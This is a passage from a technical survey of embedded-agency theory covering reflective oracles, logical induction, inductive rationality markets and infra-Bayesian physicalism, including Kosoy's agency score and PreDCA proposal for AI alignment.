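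What she should do also depends on whose interests count as hers. Demski and colleagues distinguish an agent at a single moment from the collection of moments we group into one agent over time, and FDT goes further by counting what happens to versions of her that never face the bomb. In another comment on MacAskill's essay, the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb in Left, so the person choosing cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she can reason that taking Left makes no difference to her if she is simulated and will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. An updateless agent cannot reason this way, because its utility function scores whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

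## Reflective oracles and logical induction

An agent with a successor, a twin or a predictor has to reason about something as clever as itself. If two programs predict each other by running each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Even with unlimited computing power, two agents cannot always predict each other perfectly. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever pair of choices they make, the loser would have foreseen the other's choice and switched. No pair is stable, so the two programs cannot both be perfect predictors. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish, would let a player predict ordinary programs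 but not an opponent with the same device.

There are two main ways around this. Agents can share a reflective oracle, a device that answers at random when any definite answer would be wrong. Alternatively, an agent can use logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about the agent's own reasoning, and improves them over time.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

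Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle that answers questions of the form "Does program M return 1 with probability greater than p?" M may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle is reflective if it always answers "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

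The test case is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

```
M():  ask the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability above 0.5
      if it answers "yes", return 0
      if it answers "no", return 1
```

If M returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer "yes" and M would never return 1. If M returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer "no" and M would always return 1. So M must return 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer at random, and answering "yes" half the time is consistent with M's behavior. If the threshold were 0.7, M would have to return 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer "yes" with probability 0.3.

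To prove that one oracle can do this for all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues treat it as an infinite table. Part of the table gives the probability of a "yes" to each question, and the rest gives the probability that each program returns 1. Two rules determine which tables may follow a given table:

- The new probability of a "yes" is 1 if the program's listed probability is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
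- The new probability for a program comes from looking one step ahead. If its first step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the new entry is the average of the entries for what could come next, weighted by their probabilities.

A reflective oracle is a table that is a permitted successor of itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires that any average of two permitted successors of a table is also a permitted successor, and that any limit of permitted steps from a table to its successor is also a permitted step. Both conditions hold because the oracle can randomise at the threshold. For the contrary program M, a "yes" probability of 1 must be followed by 0 and vice versa, and only 0.5 can follow itself.

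The proof also covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.5. Its answers in between can vary somewhat, which in effect allows any split of the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

### Players who are part of the scenery

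Fallenstein and colleagues want an agent that can treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its environment. They object to game theory's usual practice of starting with a list of players, because players in the real world are physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds.

Their agent asks the oracle a single question. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let u(a) be the expected utility of what happens after action a. The agent writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

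(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

and asks whether that probability is greater than one half, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. For example, suppose action 0 yields $20 and action 1 yields $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E then returns 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers "no", and the agent takes action 0. The agent never has to run E, so it doesn't matter if the environment contains other agents that are asking about it.

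Suppose two such agents play Matching Pennies, with "yes" meaning heads. If the second plays heads with probability q, the first agent's E returns 1 with probability q. If the first plays heads with probability p, the second agent's E returns 1 with probability 1 − p. So the first plays heads if q is above one half, and the second plays heads if p is below one half. Both rules can hold only if p and q are one half, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. The players' randomness comes entirely from the oracle.

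Conversely, any method for finding Nash equilibria can also find a reflective oracle's answers to certain finite sets of questions. If the questions are about programs that consult the oracle only a limited number of times, and only on questions in the set, one can build a game whose equilibria give the answers. Ten questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most three times would need a game with 70 players.

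Many games have several equilibria. When two drivers choose which side of the road to use, for example, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. For each equilibrium, there is an oracle that makes the agents play it, so the choice of shared oracle determines which side the drivers use.

The modeller has to provide a program that specifies what would happen after each action. The oracle does not supply these counterfactuals, including the logical ones that functional decision theory needs. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, so their program changes the agent's output and leaves its opponents' programs unchanged. Two identical agents therefore both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same oracle, they would cooperate if the modeller's program changed both agents' outputs together.

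### A grain of truth

These agents know what game they are playing and, through the oracle, how their opponents will play. A more realistic agent would have to learn both. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, as long as each starts by giving positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

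The condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include the other's actual strategy. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list of strategies they consider. Adding it would change what the other player expects, and therefore that player's best reply, which would have to go on the list too. To meet the condition, the list must already contain every best reply to beliefs about the strategies on it. AIXI's list of computable environments does not, because AIXI is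 harder to compute than anything on the list.

Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can produce. This class includes every computable environment and the weighted mixture of all its members, because the oracle can fill in the missing probabilities of programs that never stop. An agent can choose the best action by asking the oracle a question like the one about E, so the whole agent is a program with access to the oracle, and an environment that contains it is in the class. This agent, called reflective AIXI, can assign positive probability to a world that contains another reflective AIXI.

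A grain of truth is still not enough if the players don't know the game. In one example, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win them all by learning the pattern. Each agent has a dogmatic prior, like the one that keeps AIXI pressing the left button, so neither ever tries anything else.

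Leike and colleagues replace the Bayesian agents with ones that use Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credences, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to correct a dogmatic prior. In any computable game, for any ε above 0, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply tends to 1.

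In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players who know the game. They point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove one. Unlike in the 2016 paper, the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian. In Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the present round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomise.

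Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class of strategies could work. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that only takes actions that the random one takes with more than some minimum probability. The oracle-based class does not meet this condition. One of its strategies goes through the list of all programs, queries the oracle at step t about what the t-th program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

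A different objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that rational players randomise only if two actions are exactly equally good, and tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can use its freedom over programs that never stop to adjust the players' beliefs until the two actions tie exactly. This answers the mathematical objection, but the players' beliefs fit together because they all consult the same oracle, which makes the solution look less like something they could learn for themselves. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

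### What "limit-computable" buys

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a program that finds one in the limit. It lists all questions and builds partial oracles, the k-th of which answers the first k questions with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k. The program runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the results so far. If they are, it looks for a consistent extension to the next question, with finer probabilities. If it finds none, it backtracks.

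Each level has only finitely many candidates, and at least one consistent sequence is infinite, so the program backtracks to any given level only finitely often. Its answer to each question therefore converges to that of a reflective oracle. A function that a program can approach in this way is called limit-computable. However, an observer can't tell how close the current answer is to the limit, or whether the program is about to backtrack.

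An ordinary computer can still run the program, stop at any time and use its current answers, and the same is true of the agents built on it. AIXI itself is not limit-computable, partly because choosing the better of two actions may require knowing whether their values are exactly equal, and there may be no finite calculation that reveals this. An agent with a reflective oracle avoids this problem because it can accept a random answer when there is a tie.

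A reflective oracle therefore can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer to a question about the program itself, then do the opposite. Without randomness to prevent it, this would produce a contradiction.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents, but it still treats its own future actions as free choices. In 2023, Catt et al. introduced Self-AIXI, which also has beliefs about its own policy. It predicts how it will behave later and takes the action that would be best if that prediction is right, rather than planning its whole future. As it observes small improvements on its predicted behavior, it learns to expect more of them, so its choices can gradually approach those of a full planner.

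The original proof assumed that Self-AIXI's policy is among the policies it considers, but did not show that this holds for any class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues show that it holds for the oracle-based class. The proof also needs a limit on how much reward the agent would lose by behaving as it predicts instead of optimally. On average, this loss must not be much larger after an arbitrary action than after one that the agent expects itself to take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that this condition fails for the most natural prior, which gives more weight to shorter programs. The condition is not needed for agents that plan further and further ahead as time passes.

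Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so learning what it does teaches it nothing about what a twin will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a probability distribution over the agent's actions and percepts together, and the agent updates on both. Joint AIXI does the same, but here the class of hypotheses can include the agent. The agent must also give every action a positive probability after every history, so that it never conditions on an event with probability zero.

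The paper gives two ways to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. One uses a reflective oracle. The other uses a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose hypotheses are programs that can themselves use the predictor. If an agent uses it to forecast the world, the hypotheses include a universe containing that agent. The predictor's forecasts depend on programs that depend on its forecasts, which could lead to an infinite regress, but the paper includes a proof that a predictor with consistent forecasts exists.

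### When similar agents cooperate

The main result about cooperation concerns two identical agents that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma without knowing they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to build a reputation.

Each agent starts with credence α that the other is an exact copy of it, and credence 1 − α that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy, because both get 2 instead of 1, and loses 1 if the other is independent, whatever the other does. The agent therefore cooperates once its credence that the other is a copy is above one half.

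Every round in which both agents make the same choice is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α, the prior credence in a copy, is 0.1, and a policy drawn from the pool has an even chance of defecting in each of the first few rounds. After k rounds of mutual defection, the credence in a copy is α / (α + (1 − α) · m), where m is the chance that an independent policy would have defected in all k rounds.

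| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence in a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.47 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.64 | Cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fifth round onward. But if a fifth of the pool would always defect, m never falls below 0.2 and the credence in a copy never rises above 0.36, so the two agents defect forever even though they are identical. They would cooperate only if α were above 1/6.

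*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a reason to expect a high α. A universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different programs of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes favours copies. This is reasonable for programs that someone has copied, but it is harder to say how similar two agents with only similar upbringings would be under such a prior.

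In the long run, these agents reach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Outside repeated games with known payoffs, however, the standard is very weak. The paper proves that any combination of deterministic policies forms such an equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, because an agent may have false beliefs about actions it never takes.

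An agent that leaves itself out of its model can also cooperate. It will do so if it considers an environment in which the opponent copies its action, because it then thinks that its cooperation causes the opponent's. This hypothesis is false, but nothing the agent observes would reveal that. The advantage of including the agent in its own model is that cooperation then follows from a true and fairly natural belief.

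### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction deals with a more basic limitation, which is that even an agent with no rivals may not know whether a difficult mathematical claim is true or what a long calculation will produce. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines what makes credences in such claims good before anyone has proved them.

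"Logical Induction" describes a market that sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence on each day. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so its price serves as the market's credence in that sentence. A theorem prover gradually lists the consequences of some axioms. Traders are programs that decide what to buy and sell on each day n, and they must run in time polynomial in n. Their orders must change continuously with the prices.

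A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings and losses count as possible if they result from some assignment of true and false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the theorem prover has listed so far. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it.

Suppose the market prices "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" at $0.05 and its negation at $0.75. A share in each costs $0.80 in total, and exactly one of the two will pay $1. A trader can profit by buying 1 − s shares in each sentence, where s is the sum of the two prices. Here it buys 0.2 of each for $0.16 and is certain to collect $0.20. If the prices add up to $1.10, it sells 0.1 of each, which brings in $0.11 against a debt of $0.10. Its profit is (1 − s)² each time, and the strategy requires no knowledge of pi. If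 s did not approach 1, the trader would eventually make unlimited profits without risk. So in a logical inductor, the sum of the prices of a sentence and its negation must approach $1.

Other traders make the market learn from patterns. Suppose a fast program can list true claims whose proofs take a very long time. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below $0.90 and its previous purchase has paid out. It never risks more than the price of one share, and it earns at least ten cents on each. To avoid exploitation, the market must learn to price these claims near $1 long before their proofs arrive.

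Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices. Their algorithm gradually adds traders from a list of all of them, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders could make at most a tiny profit. Another fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist, because orders change continuously with prices.

This continuity lets the market price sentences about its own prices without contradiction, as coin tosses let a reflective oracle answer questions about itself. Take the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is at or above $0.50, the sentence is false and they should sell. With one such sentence for each day, the market's prices approach $0.50. A trader that could switch instantly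 from buying to selling at exactly $0.50 might still profit, but the rules do not allow such traders.

### Trusting tomorrow's prices

The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that relies on proof from accepting in general that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor can have a similar kind of trust in its own later credences. Roughly, for a sentence φ, a later day and a threshold p,

P_today(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

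The market's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above 80 per cent, should be at least about 80 per cent.

Suppose the market valued φ at only $0.60 on the condition that next year's price is above $0.80. A trader could buy φ on that condition, with the purchase cancelled if the condition fails. If it holds, the trader can sell next year for more than $0.20 above what it paid. A market that kept making this mistake would lose unlimited money.

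The result is weaker than the trust that Fallenstein and Soares wanted for self-improving agents, because it is approximate, holds only in the long run, and uses a slightly blurred threshold to keep trades continuous. It also concerns only beliefs, so an agent may be right to trust its later credences and still doubt that its later self will act well on them.

### From credences to choices

An agent could try to use a logical inductor to choose between the $5 note and the $10 note by comparing the expected payoffs conditional on each choice. But the inductor's market corrects these conditional estimates only through bets that are called off if the agent takes the other note. If the agent always takes the $5, every bet on the payoff from taking the $10 is called off. A trader that correctly values the $10 note at $10 can then never profit from doing so, and the market may never correct an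 estimate that is too low.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the idea of a market directly to choices. In each of an endless series of decisions, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then sees the actual reward. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The theory requires that the agent not keep overestimating its rewards on average. It also requires that the agent not ignore a hypothesis whose promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, unless the agent has tested the hypothesis repeatedly and the actual rewards fell short of those promised.

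One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis has some money and bids an amount equal to the reward it promises. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the decision and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than it collects eventually runs out of money.

If the agent has been taking the $5 in the repeated five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $9 will outbid any that promises $5. It earns a dollar each time the agent follows it. Other hypotheses can then bid more, until the agent expects close to $10. The agent will try the $10 regardless of what it can prove about what would happen if it did.

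The tests do not have to be random. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that explores unpredictably learns to take both boxes. But if the predictor can foresee which hypothesis will win the auction, it fills the opaque box whenever the agent is about to test one-boxing. One-boxing then yields the promised $1,000,000, whereas taking both boxes does not yield a promised $1,001,000.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, roughly, a group of these agents can settle on any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent can guarantee itself only 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 2, is a possible result. The theorem does not determine which of the possible outcomes a given group will reach.

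### What someone must supply

None of these constructions is a practical way to build an agent. A program can converge to a reflective oracle, but with no guarantee of how quickly. The known algorithm for logical induction is computable but far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern only the long run, so the market would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary ones. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. It can also learn only about decisions that keep recurring, so the theory offers little help with one-time decisions.

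These approaches also leave open what the agent is and what it wants. In Fallenstein and colleagues' construction, the modeller gives the agent its two actions, its utility function and the program that specifies what each action would lead to. A logical inductor has no actions or goals. Oesterheld and colleagues give their agent a list of options for each decision and tell it the reward afterwards.

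*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes furthest towards putting the agent inside the world, but every universe the agent considers must still produce an alternating series of actions and percepts, with a reward in each percept. Before the agent forms any beliefs, someone must therefore decide which events in the world count as its actions and which count as rewards.

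## Agents as programs that the universe runs

In 2021 the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that starts with the world instead of an agent's actions and percepts. It describes the universe from no particular viewpoint and then determines which programs the universe runs. Some of those programs are agents, and an agent that knows its own source code can look for itself among them.

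### A towel over the camera

The laws of physics are short, but they describe fields and particles, not what a camera records. An agent such as AIXI predicts only its own percepts, so to use a physical hypothesis it needs "bridge rules" that translate particles into pixels. These rules are long and messy, which undermines the agent's preference for simple hypotheses, as Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

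Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. The robot might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. AIXI would take this hypothesis seriously, because "all pixels black" is a short description of its input and adds only a few bits. A physicist would dismiss it, because the same event is extremely complicated to describe in terms of particles. AIXI also can't explain its own existence by evolution, since none of its hypotheses describes a world without AIXI.

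Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses contain no bridge rules. If a hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent's source code on certain inputs, the agent should expect to observe those inputs.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel developed for agents that cannot hold a complete and true hypothesis about the world. In an example from the interview, an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it cannot learn to predict those on odd days. If a Bayesian agent treats the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses when a third of them are ones, it may fail to learn the even-day pattern, because its hypotheses have to predict all the bits.

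An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the even days and leave the odd ones open. It is a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities over the members of the set. This is Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each policy π at its worst expected utility,

value(π) = min E_P[U | π], over all distributions P in the set,

and picks the policy with the highest value. If the true environment fits the set, the agent can expect at least that much.

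Updating such a set is harder than it looks. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one. The agent wins a prize if the ball is yellow. Otherwise it hears only that the ball is not yellow, and wins if it correctly guesses whether the ball is red or black. Before the draw, a plan to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, but a plan to guess red could win with a probability as low as 1/3, so the agent should plan to guess black.

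The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, the worst case for black is 0, since there may be no black balls, and the worst case for red is 1/3, so it would abandon its plan and bet on red. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by still counting, for each distribution, what the agent would have earned had the ball been yellow. Black is then still worth 2/3 in the worst case and red 1/3. This resembles updateless decision theory. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent rule earlier.

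### When does a universe run a program?

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of a list of programs. Formally, it is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y gives an output for every program and x is a complete physical history. Different hypotheses can describe physics in different terms, such as quantum fields or the cells of a Game of Life.

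The outputs are left open, even though arithmetic settles them, because whether anything in the universe calculates 7 × 9 depends on whether the universe would be different if the answer were different. Marcus Ogren explains this in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If a physical history is equally consistent with the answers 16 and 42, then nobody in it has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out mentally, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. This notion of computing is broad enough to include a floor with tiles in a 7-by-9 grid.

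Kosoy and Appel turn the idea into a calculation called the bridge transform. It adds a third variable to the hypothesis, the set α of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If α contains only one output for a program, the universe runs that program. A small example has one program that outputs 0 or 1, and two universes whose physical state is also 0 or 1.

| Universe | State if the program outputs 0 | State if it outputs 1 |
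|---|---|---|
| Copies the bit | 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the bit | 0 | 0 |

The transform allows a set α only if replacing the output with any other member of α, while keeping the physical state fixed, gives a combination that the hypothesis also allows. Suppose the output and the state are both 0. In the copying universe, α cannot be {0, 1}, because the hypothesis rules out an output of 1 with a state of 0. So α must be {0}, and the universe runs the program. In the universe that ignores the bit, the hypothesis allows that combination, so α can be {0, 1} and the program need not be running.

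Imperfect copying gives an answer in between. Suppose the state is 1 with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions share 0.2 of their probability on state 1 and 0.1 on state 0, so the chance that the program is not running is at most 0.3.

Ordinary probabilities don't work here because, with Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program would always count as running. Suppose the hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2 in the universe that ignores the bit. Changing every 1 to a 0 would give the output 0 a probability of 1, which the hypothesis does not allow. The transform therefore rejects α = {0, 1} and counts the program as running, although nothing physical depends on it.

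For the same reason, the agent has to leave its own program's outputs open. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the possibilities in which its program behaves as the policy prescribes. This is how the theory handles logical counterfactuals. Kosoy says infra-Bayesian agents behave more or less like FDT agents in Newcomb's problem.

An agent defined as a program has inputs and outputs but no fixed location. If the universe runs the program in two robots, the agent is in both. If damp jams a thermostat's switch, the universe has stopped running the thermostat's rule there. Kosoy and Appel still assume a list of possible actions and observations, so the agent still has an interface, but it belongs to a program rather than a region of space. Ogren adds that formal guarantees would still need assumptions, such as an uncorrupted memory.

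However, whether the universe runs a program may not be entirely objective. If a mathematical fact is certain under a hypothesis, the transform counts that fact as physically present, so the answer seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent that has learned the fact is part of the universe, and that its memory now depends on the fact. This reply is reasonable, but they have not developed it into a theorem, and it is less clear what to say when two observers with different knowledge describe the same universe.

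### Scoring a program as an agent

A universe that runs a program for 7 × 9 does not thereby contain an agent. Kosoy therefore needs a way to pick out the agents among the programs, and sets out several versions of one in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*. In the simplest, a policy π has the following score for a utility function U:

score = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π, judged by U] − K(U).

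K(U) is the description complexity of U. If 1 random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as π, the first term is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If U takes 6 bits to describe, the score is 10 − 6 = 4 bits. A policy's agency is its highest score across all utility functions. In the full version, the observer also chooses a prior for the agent and subtracts the bits needed to describe that prior.

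The same numbers help to infer what an agent wants. According to *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, the probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well].

Each extra bit of score therefore doubles the probability. Suppose a second utility function takes 9 bits to describe, and only 1 random policy in 4,096 (2¹²) does as well by it as the agent does. Its score is 12 − 9 = 3 bits, so it is half as likely as the first, even though random policies match the agent less often on it.

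As in Orseau and colleagues' comparison, the penalty for complexity rules out contrived goals. For example, a table meets the goal of being exactly the table it is extremely well. If a full description of the table takes a million bits, the first term might be as high as a million, but stating the goal also takes about a million bits, so the score is close to zero.

The formula in *PreDCA* agrees with Kosoy's posts, although the explanation beside it mistakenly refers to random policies that do worse. The score also depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn, which *PreDCA* does not specify. Suppose a rock could "act" or "do nothing" at each of 1,000 moments and always does nothing. If every sequence of choices were equally likely, a random policy would match the rock with probability 2^(−1000). The goal of always doing nothing might take 10 bits to describe, so the rock would score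 1,000 − 10 = 990 and look like a strong agent. Kosoy avoids this by giving policies with shorter programs more probability, as AIXI's prior does with environments. A random policy then always does nothing with probability of about 2^(−10), so the rock scores about zero.

Weighting policies this way also means the score can't be much higher than the length of the shortest program for the policy. A thermostat will never score well, however warm it keeps the room, because its rule is short.

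Short programs can also be clever. A commenter on Kosoy's overview pointed out that a general planning algorithm needs only a utility function and a very large limit on computing time, which a few bits can specify. Such a program might pursue its goal almost perfectly and still score close to zero. Orseau and colleagues had a similar problem with devices that contain a planner. Kosoy agrees with the commenter and regards this version as a toy model. A more realistic version would also penalize programs for their computing time.

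Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. She does not know whether the two versions always agree up to a constant. She also conjectured that a perfectly agentic policy would determine its utility function, up to local changes of zero and unit. After a commenter raised doubts, she agreed that this was false as stated. For example, changing the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes can leave its policy optimal.

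### Finding the people who built an AI

PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is Kosoy's proposal for an AI that works out whom it should help. She has since renamed it twice, most recently to Computational Superimitation. It combines the bridge transform with the agency score:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI uses the bridge transform to find the programs that are running, and the score to find the agents among them.
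2. It looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed some other policy under which the universe would never have run the AI's program.
3. It picks out its user from the precursors.
4. It infers the user's utility function from the user's program and chooses the policy that is best by that function. If several candidates remain, it combines their utility functions.

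An engineer who could have cancelled the project is a precursor, but so are her parents, and a colleague who could have cut the power might be one too. PreDCA therefore favours the agent with the closest causal connection to the AI at startup, such as the person at the keyboard. Infinitely many programs could produce the behaviour the AI observes in that person, so PreDCA chooses the one with the highest agency score.

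The AI may also consider hypotheses in which a far more intelligent being is simulating it, perhaps to manipulate it. The simulator would be a precursor too, and a very close one. Kosoy proposes rejecting candidates whose ability is well outside the human range, but no existing classifier can do this reliably.

PreDCA defines the user as she was before the AI started. The AI tries to satisfy that earlier version of her, so it gains nothing by changing what she wants.

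The definition of a precursor has a problem when a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer will build the AI. Supposing that she does not would then contradict the hypothesis, and the bridge transform would give no useful answer. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

The last step has a more basic difficulty. Kosoy expects that the utility function can be inferred exactly, if at all, only for a nearly perfect agent, which would need no help. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefits of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy hopes that an AI could still improve on the user by having better computing hardware. PreDCA remains an informal proposal, and she expects that proving it works will require much more theory.

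### More computation can never be worse

In the universe that ignores the bit, the bridge transform allows α to be {0, 1}, {0}, or {1}. The transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it is not. Kosoy and Appel chose this because a closer look at a universe may reveal small features that depend on further programs, so a rough description should not rule those programs out.

The transform cannot exclude a program from a universe, even an empty one. Combined with worst-case reasoning, this leads to a strange result called the monotonicity principle. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of −5 to a universe that runs a program simulating a mind in agony, and 0 to an empty universe. The agent has to allow for the possibility that the program is also running in the empty universe. In the worst case both universes are worth −5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the empty one.

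In general, the agent must behave as if running more computations could never make things worse, so it must treat the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, this means that nothing is worse than death, and that creating an extra copy of the agent never makes things worse, whatever happens to the copy.

Most people think some lives would be worse than no life at all, so this is a serious objection to a theory meant to represent human preferences. Kosoy and Appel considered it the theory's most objectionable feature. They suggested that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that someone who prefers death to torture may not be certain that death is the end. It is hard to believe that everyone with that preference has this doubt. They also argued that an AI with such values would rarely choose wrongly in practice,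 because the error matters mostly when the only alternative to destroying everything is something even worse.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, April 2025) removes the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy. Its new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical facts leave as many outputs open as the hypothesis allows. In the universe that ignores the bit, the transform keeps α = {0, 1} and drops {0} and {1}. The program is then definitely not running, and the agent can prefer an empty universe to one with a mind in agony.

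Making a hypothesis more specific could only rule out possibilities under the original transform, but it can add them under the conservative one. Suppose the universe has only one possible physical state. If the hypothesis leaves the program's output completely open, the program counts as not running under the conservative transform. If we narrow the hypothesis by specifying that the output is 1, α becomes {1} and the program counts as running, which the broader hypothesis had excluded.

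Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody has yet shown whether it does. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. In particular, there are no proven bounds on a physicalist agent's regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than the best policy would have.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

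Researchers have begun to test the less ambitious half of the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) reports a working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. When given a single distribution instead of a set, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

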